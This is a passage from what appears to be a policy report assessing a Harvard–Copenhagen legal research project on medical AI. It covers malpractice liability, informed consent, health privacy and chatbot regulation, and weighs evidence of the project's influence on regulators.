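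This reply works better for the doctor who rejects unusual advice than for the one who follows it. A judge has no such reason to dismiss a case against the doctor who follows it, so jurors' sympathy could matter at trial or in settlement talks. Following unusual advice therefore looks less risky than it did in 2019, but still riskier than rejecting it.

The sympathy may also be weaker than it first appeared. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. The four cases ranked in the same order, but the gap between following and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the gap between following and rejecting unusual advice was no longer significant. The researchers also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely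 heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. These doctors rated following the AI at about 6 out of 7 whether its advice was standard or unusual. They all came from academic hospitals, so they may not be typical of court experts.

In a mock-juror study that Medicine@Brown (2025) describes, participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly if an AI had found it. When both had missed it, half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports another study, from March 2026, by researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice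 rather than once. Jurors' reactions may matter more in these cases than in cases about drug doses, because a missed bleed is harder to compare with a fixed standard.

### Should the hospital pay?

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, such as nurses. But many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, a patient generally has to show that it presented the doctor as its own. A hospital can also be liable for carelessly choosing its medical staff, and a patient might argue that the same should apply to carelessly choosing an AI system.

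Claims against developers are harder. Most courts have treated health software as a service that advises a doctor, and have hesitated to apply the strict liability that makers of defective products face. Federal law also protects some developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. But only three AI devices had passed that review by 2024. Most AI devices had come through the 510(k) pathway, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court had let patients sue over a device cleared that way.

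In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them, an arrangement called enterprise liability. This is mainly because the same AI can perform well in one place and badly in another, and a hospital can test it on its own patients. Hospitals need the right information to do this, so Price and Cohen would shift liability to developers who keep that information secret. For example, the maker of the insulin program could be liable for injuries to a hospital's teenage patients if it refused to reveal whose records it had used.

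The patient would no longer have to work out which doctor, nurse or contractor was at fault, but would still have to show that negligence caused the injury. If courts kept treating the 75 mg dose as negligent, the hospital would pay for the 20 patients harmed when doctors followed the AI and for none of the 80 harmed when doctors ignored it. Making hospitals pay would improve testing and monitoring, but it would not by itself free doctors to follow good advice that is unusual.

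Shifting liability from doctors to hospitals might also discourage hospitals from using AI that helps patients. Price, Gerke and Cohen give an example in which doctors, hospitals and developers each pay for 50 out of 150 injuries. Using AI then makes hospitals responsible for the doctors' share too, so they pay for two-thirds of all injuries. If the AI cuts injuries to 60, hospitals pay for 40 and are better off. But if it cuts them only to 90, hospitals pay for 60 and have a reason to refuse the AI, even though 60 fewer patients are injured.

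Contracts can change who finally pays. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, accepts liability for injuries the system causes and carries malpractice insurance. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) advises hospitals to use their bargaining power to make other developers share the cost. Small hospitals may have less bargaining power, which is a reason to put the developer's duty into law, as Price and Cohen propose.

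Legal scholars disagree about how far to depart from ordinary negligence. Sundholm (2025) proposes common enterprise liability, which would hold businesses that work together liable as one for harm from opaque medical AI. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch tort law beyond its principles. This objection applies less to Price and Cohen's version of enterprise liability because it still requires negligence.

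*Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, raises a more practical difficulty. The best liability rule depends on whether the records can separate the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow treatment. Developers can design both those records and the AI's advice. A developer might hand over all its records and still have recorded too little to reveal its own mistakes, so Price and Cohen's rule would also need to specify what developers must record.

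Courts have rarely tested these ideas. The law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports little case law on who owes what to a patient injured through AI, and no clear framework for claims against developers. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66% of the public and 57% of physicians held the physician responsible for errors in care involving AI, while 33% of the public and 44% of physicians held the vendor responsible.

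### Must doctors tell patients about the AI?

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains the risks, but does not mention that an AI system suggested the operation. As Cohen reads American case law, this omission would usually be lawful. This article also came out of the first grant.

Some states ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others ask what a reasonable patient would consider important. Cohen thinks the choice of test matters less than what a court compares the AI to. If the court likens it to a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, a doctor need not mention it, because nobody expects a doctor to list every influence on a recommendation.

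Cohen compares an opaque algorithm to aspirin, which doctors can recommend without explaining how it works because they have good reason to believe that it does. A critic could instead compare the algorithm to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and any patient would want to know if a doctor relied on one. The aspirin comparison holds only for properly tested AI. Cohen considers making doctors disclose their reliance on untested AI, but asks why the law should not simply require the tests.

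Cohen would argue for a duty to disclose the use of AI by comparing the AI to a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case, a patient agreed to an operation by one surgeon and another performed it. Someone who consults a famous diagnostician might also object to unknowingly receiving a junior colleague's opinion. The comparison is stronger when doctors adopt the AI's recommendations automatically. Cohen doubts that it would persuade a court in the ordinary case, where the AI is one influence among many.

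Cohen thinks a patient has a stronger claim if the doctor lies when asked about AI, or if a hospital uses AI to save money rather than to improve care. Hospitals might also have their own duty to obtain informed consent. In a Utah case, a hospital moved a badly injured child using a ventilator it had only for a sales demonstration. The machine failed and the child died. The court held that a hospital must obtain informed consent when it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment under its control. Cohen notes that the decision has had little influence, but it could apply to a hospital that installs AI without testing it locally.

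Cohen argues against always telling patients about AI. A vague line about machine learning on a form would inform nobody, he says, while a real explanation would take time and might obscure more important risks or lead patients to reject good advice. A survey can't settle what patients consider important, because their views depend partly on how familiar AI is, and that depends partly on whether doctors have to mention it.

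The most serious challenge comes from *Race in the Machine*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, which argues that it may be unjust not to tell people of colour that their health is being managed by a technology that probably encodes centuries of unequal treatment. Cohen discusses a real algorithm that used the cost of care to estimate how ill patients were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Cohen argues that an ordinary doctor could not have known this, and that review before sale is a better place to catch it. He is right about finding the bias, but when a hospital uses a tool that nobody has checked, disclosure would at least let patients ask about it.

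However, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that disclosure should not become an excuse. They want bioethicists to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit patients and treat them fairly. Telling a patient about a biased tool respects the patient's choices but does not fulfill the other two duties.

Gerke still reads the law much as Cohen did. She told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors don't legally have to disclose their use of AI in most cases, unless the patient asks or the tool plays a material part in a procedure. Ethically, she thinks they should disclose more as the AI's role grows. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, also look beyond the legal minimum and suggest building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together.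 In *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a Petrie-Flom Center podcast that Cohen hosts, the patient Cynthia Chauhan says "I am not anti AI, but I am cautious AI" and asks for something similar.

### Recordings, chatbots and wellness apps

Since 2025 the project has written more about tools that collect what patients and doctors say. The Petrie-Flom Center lists a May 2026 article in *NEJM AI* by Taylor Anderson and colleagues on consent to ambient AI, which records an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Federal law generally lets people record their own conversations, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent. The simplest way to comply everywhere is to ask everyone in the room, including relatives, for consent before recording. Their consent to being recorded doesn't settle what the software company may do with the recording.

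An employer could use the same recordings to measure how long a doctor listens or how often the doctor overrules the AI. Cohen, Ifeoma Ajunwa and Ravi Parikh warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2025 that clinicians risk becoming "quantified workers". HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers patients' information but not data on how doctors work. Hospitals could agree with their staff to limit the use of such data for discipline. Price and Cohen's liability proposal might make those limits harder to obtain, because a hospital that pays for every negligent injury has more reason to watch its doctors.

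HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually does not protect someone who describes symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen discussed these disclosures in *JAMA* in June 2026, and Cohen's slides on generative AI list "prompt privacy" among the newer issues. One remedy is a law that protects health information no matter who holds it. Washington State moved in that direction in 2023 by requiring companies not covered by HIPAA to get consent before collecting health data they do not need for the service a customer has requested.

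Wellness apps also pose an emotional risk. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and Cohen argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025 that users can become dependent on an AI companion, or grieve when the company changes it. An app that promises to improve mood, without claiming to treat depression, can often avoid FDA regulation as a medical device, even if lonely or depressed people use it as therapy. De Freitas and Cohen call for safeguards within the apps.

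California has made some safeguards compulsory. Cohen and De Freitas discussed a "first in the nation" law on chatbots, minors and suicide in *JAMA* in December 2025. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. But the duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, so a teenager who claims to be an adult may never see the reminders.

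## Have the projects changed health AI policy?

Cohen and several collaborators have spoken to health officials about AI, and Minssen has helped advise the World Health Organization (WHO) on it. It is much harder to show that any of them changed a policy. The Petrie-Flom Center made its strongest claim in its November 2023 announcement of the second grant, writing that the group had "addressed and been cited by" the FDA, the WHO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries. The center did not name the speakers, occasions or documents.

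Talks to three official bodies and citations by each of them are six separate claims, and neither a talk nor a citation amounts to influence. An official can listen to a talk and do nothing, or cite an article only to disagree with it. The evidence is easier to judge when sorted into four grades: speaking to an official body, advising it, being cited by it, and seeing it adopt a proposal.

### Events and books

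The Petrie-Flom Center devoted its 2020 annual conference to the future of medical device regulation. Because of the pandemic, it turned the conference into a podcast series, which averaged 1,200 listeners an episode, according to its *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2020*. Its online events that spring drew at most 450 live viewers. The center does not say how many of the podcast's listeners worked for regulators, so the podcast's audience figure shows little more than interest in the subject. Cambridge University Press published the book that came out of the conference, *The Future of Medical Device Regulation*, in 2022, with Cohen, Minssen, Price and Shachar among its five editors.

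PMAIL's best chance to reach regulators directly was an international roundtable on health AI, planned for spring 2020. Regulators from 20 countries had agreed to come to Harvard for discussions and working groups with scholars. The center postponed the meeting because of the pandemic, probably to late 2021 or early 2022. The center's accounts of PMAIL for the next three years don't mention the roundtable, so it may never have taken place.

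In 2020 the center also said that PMAIL would release a podcast about AI in health care. Cohen later hosted *Petrie Dishes*, with seven episodes on technologies such as digital pills and social robots. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2023* credits the podcast to a separate project on diagnosing illness at home, which the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded. That project also produced a "Regulatory Roadmap" for digital diagnostics, written for policymakers. Because Cohen worked on both projects, readers could easily credit PMAIL with the other project's work.

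Officials spoke at the Copenhagen symposium that closed the first programme in June 2023. The agenda (CeBIL, 2023) lists a keynote on AI by a digital health officer from the WHO's European office and a talk by the president of Greece's competition authority. Cohen's session on precision medicine and AI took up 75 minutes of the two days and included a talk by Shachar on who should regulate medical AI and how. Scholars can influence officials at such meetings, but the influence can also run the other way, and in this case the WHO officer was speaking to the lawyers. The funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, was also interested in influence, and its senior vice president for impact opened the symposium with a talk on how the foundation assesses the impact of work like CeBIL's.

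In 2024 Cohen and Barry Solaiman, a law professor in Qatar, published the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, which is free online. The Petrie-Flom Center lists it among the project's publications in its annual reports for both 2024 and 2025, so adding up the yearly lists counts it twice.

Recent events have been mostly academic. In June 2024 Cohen gave a 20-minute talk in Copenhagen on whether medical AI must be explainable, according to Uniavisen's *Current ethical and legal issues in medical AI* (2024). On 7 March 2025 he discussed the law and ethics of medical AI with Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, at an online event the center organised with Harvard Medical School's bioethics center. In November 2025 the Copenhagen researchers finished their series of posts on the Harvard blog. The series covered data protection, clinical trials and generative AI,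 according to CeBIL's *Innovation, Law, and Ethics in International Bioscience* (2025).

On 20 February 2026, Cohen, Minssen and Solaiman compared countries' approaches to health AI in a one-hour webinar. Harvard College's *An International Comparison* (2026) credits Harvard's Oswald DeN. Cammann Fund with supporting the webinar and does not mention the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Past Events* page lists ten events from that day to 19 November 2026, and the webinar is the only one labelled as being about AI in medicine. In May 2026 Cohen also spoke in a webinar series run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF CODEX, *CODEX's AI and Diagnosis Webinar Series*, 2026), so that talk counts as his own activity rather than the project's.

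The center can also reach companies directly. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2021*, which covers July 2021 to June 2022, the center discussed medical devices and AI with its roundtable of senior health lawyers, whose members included the legal heads of Google Health and Medtronic. Advice given there could change what a company does without any new law, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

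### Who spoke to officials, and who advised them?

The FDA's website hosts the slides of Cohen's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Health Care*, which are the best evidence that Cohen has addressed the agency. The slides are undated and do not name the meeting, but they include a study of racial bias from October 2019, so the talk came after that. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government, host similar slides from Cohen's *Big Data, AI, and Health Care, Legal and Ethical Issues*. These do not name the occasion either, but they cite an article that Cohen and Price published in 2019.

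Both sets of slides divide the life of a medical algorithm into four phases: acquiring data, building and validating the model, testing it in real settings, and distributing it widely. Cohen lists issues under each phase, such as consent, trade secrecy and the role of regulators. He may have proposed answers aloud, but the slides don't include any, so comparing them with a later rule can't show whether the agency took his advice.

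On 2 November 2020, Cohen and Price met people who could act on their ideas at a closed meeting hosted by the American Health Law Association (AHLA), a professional body. AHLA's *Convener on Artificial Intelligence and Health Law* lists 13 participants, including Bakul Patel, who directed the FDA's digital health division, two people from the health department's office for health information technology, and one from the Federal Trade Commission. Lawyers from Google Health and Microsoft also took part.

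About ten weeks later, the FDA published an action plan for AI-based medical software. The timing suggests that the discussion may have influenced the plan, but the agency had been working on the subject since at least 2019. AHLA kept out the public and the press and later published a white paper on the main themes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone's remarks affected the plan, or whose.

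The evidence of contact with the OECD and legislators comes from speaker biographies. The Harvard Club of Eastern Michigan's *Speaker Spotlight* (2026) states that Cohen has addressed the OECD and members of the US and South Korean legislatures on medical AI policy. The Regulatory Review's *Examining the Evolving Landscape of Medical AI* (2025) also mentions the OECD. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the second source adds little evidence.

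The Harvard Club's biography of Cohen mentions only one public official he advised on policy, then-Vice President Kamala Harris, and that advice was about reproductive rights. His testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee was about genetic privacy, which is close to PMAIL's work on 23andMe but is not about medical AI.

Minssen has the clearest advisory role on AI. He sat on the expert group behind the WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. Effy Vayena, a bioethicist at ETH Zurich, co-chaired it and later spoke in Cohen's session at the 2023 symposium, but that guest talk does not make her WHO work part of the Copenhagen programme. Minssen's role better supports the Petrie-Flom Center's claim, because he contributes to PMAIL and the claim's phrase "the group" can reasonably include him. It would still be wrong to credit Cohen or the Harvard project with his seat.

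Cohen was one of many contributors to the JAMA Summit report on AI, led by Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh and published in October 2025. Its recommendations include better ways to evaluate and monitor AI tools, which Cohen has called for since 2019. But JAMA is a medical journal, so contributing to its summit is not the same as advising a public body. With so many authors, it is also hard to credit any one recommendation to him.

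### Which official documents cite them?

The claim about citations is the hardest to check, because the center does not name the citing documents. Confirming it would mean searching the reference lists of FDA, WHO and OECD publications on health AI from before November 2023. The center's annual reports for the three years to June 2023 do not narrow the search, because they describe PMAIL's publications mainly by topic, such as privacy, liability and medical devices.

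The Petrie-Flom Center gave more detail about its psychedelics project. It named an article by Mason Marks, who leads the project with Cohen, and the case in which a federal appeals court cited the article in the year to June 2022. It also said the project's researchers had given expert commentary to bodies including the FDA, the Washington State Senate and the Seattle City Council.

PMAIL's entry includes nothing comparable, but it could easily have left out a citation by the WHO, because the Petrie-Flom Center seems to have put little work into the entry. The center reused most of its text from a year earlier, and in both years it described the coming year as PMAIL's last.

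Even a confirmed citation might be weak evidence of influence on policy. An agency could cite the 2019 JAMA article on liability, for example, as a convenient summary of American malpractice law without accepting any of its advice. A citation would be much stronger evidence if the agency gave the group's work as its reason for a new requirement.

### Has anyone adopted their proposals?

The center does not name any PMAIL proposal that a public body has adopted. The FDA proposed its change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Babic, Gerke and colleagues discussed that proposal in a *Science* article on adaptive algorithms in December, so their article was not the source of the plans.

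The article therefore cannot have caused the April proposal, but the group could have influenced it earlier in other ways. For example, FDA staff could have read Price's 2017 article on regulating black-box medicine. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, in the year to June 2019 the FDA's chief counsel took part in one of the center's events, and federal agencies invited its leaders and staff to roundtables in Washington. The center does not name those agencies or say that the roundtables were about AI, so this shows only that the group had opportunities to be heard.

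The article could also have affected what the FDA did after December 2019. If it did, the agency would probably have put more weight on monitoring, which Babic and colleagues ranked above advance plans. But the FDA's April paper had already called for manufacturers to monitor how their products perform in real use, so its later interest in monitoring could have grown out of its own proposal. In 2025, Babic and colleagues published their study of the FDA's injury reports, and the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the study may not have prompted the request.

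If the FDA adopted a less common idea that the group had proposed, such as regular tests of whether similar patients get similar results, that would be stronger evidence of the group's influence. Any influence the group had was not enough to make the agency put monitoring first, which was their main disagreement.

Public comments could help settle the question. The FDA invited comments on its discussion paper in spring 2019, and a submission from the group would show what it told the agency months before the *Science* article came out. The submission would not show that the agency agreed, since the FDA does not have to answer such comments one by one. The center's accounts of PMAIL mention no filings with the FDA or the health department, but they are too brief for the omission to mean much.

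In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations on using AI in medical care. These put most of the burden of compliance on individual hospitals and clinics. Cohen and colleagues later wrote in JAMA that the recommendations were a good start but needed changes to reduce the burden, especially on small hospital systems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026).

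Their article could not have influenced recommendations that already existed, but it could affect the next version. If the Joint Commission later asks less of small hospitals, Cohen and colleagues might deserve some of the credit. But small hospitals also have good reason to ask for less, so the change alone would not show who persuaded the Commission.
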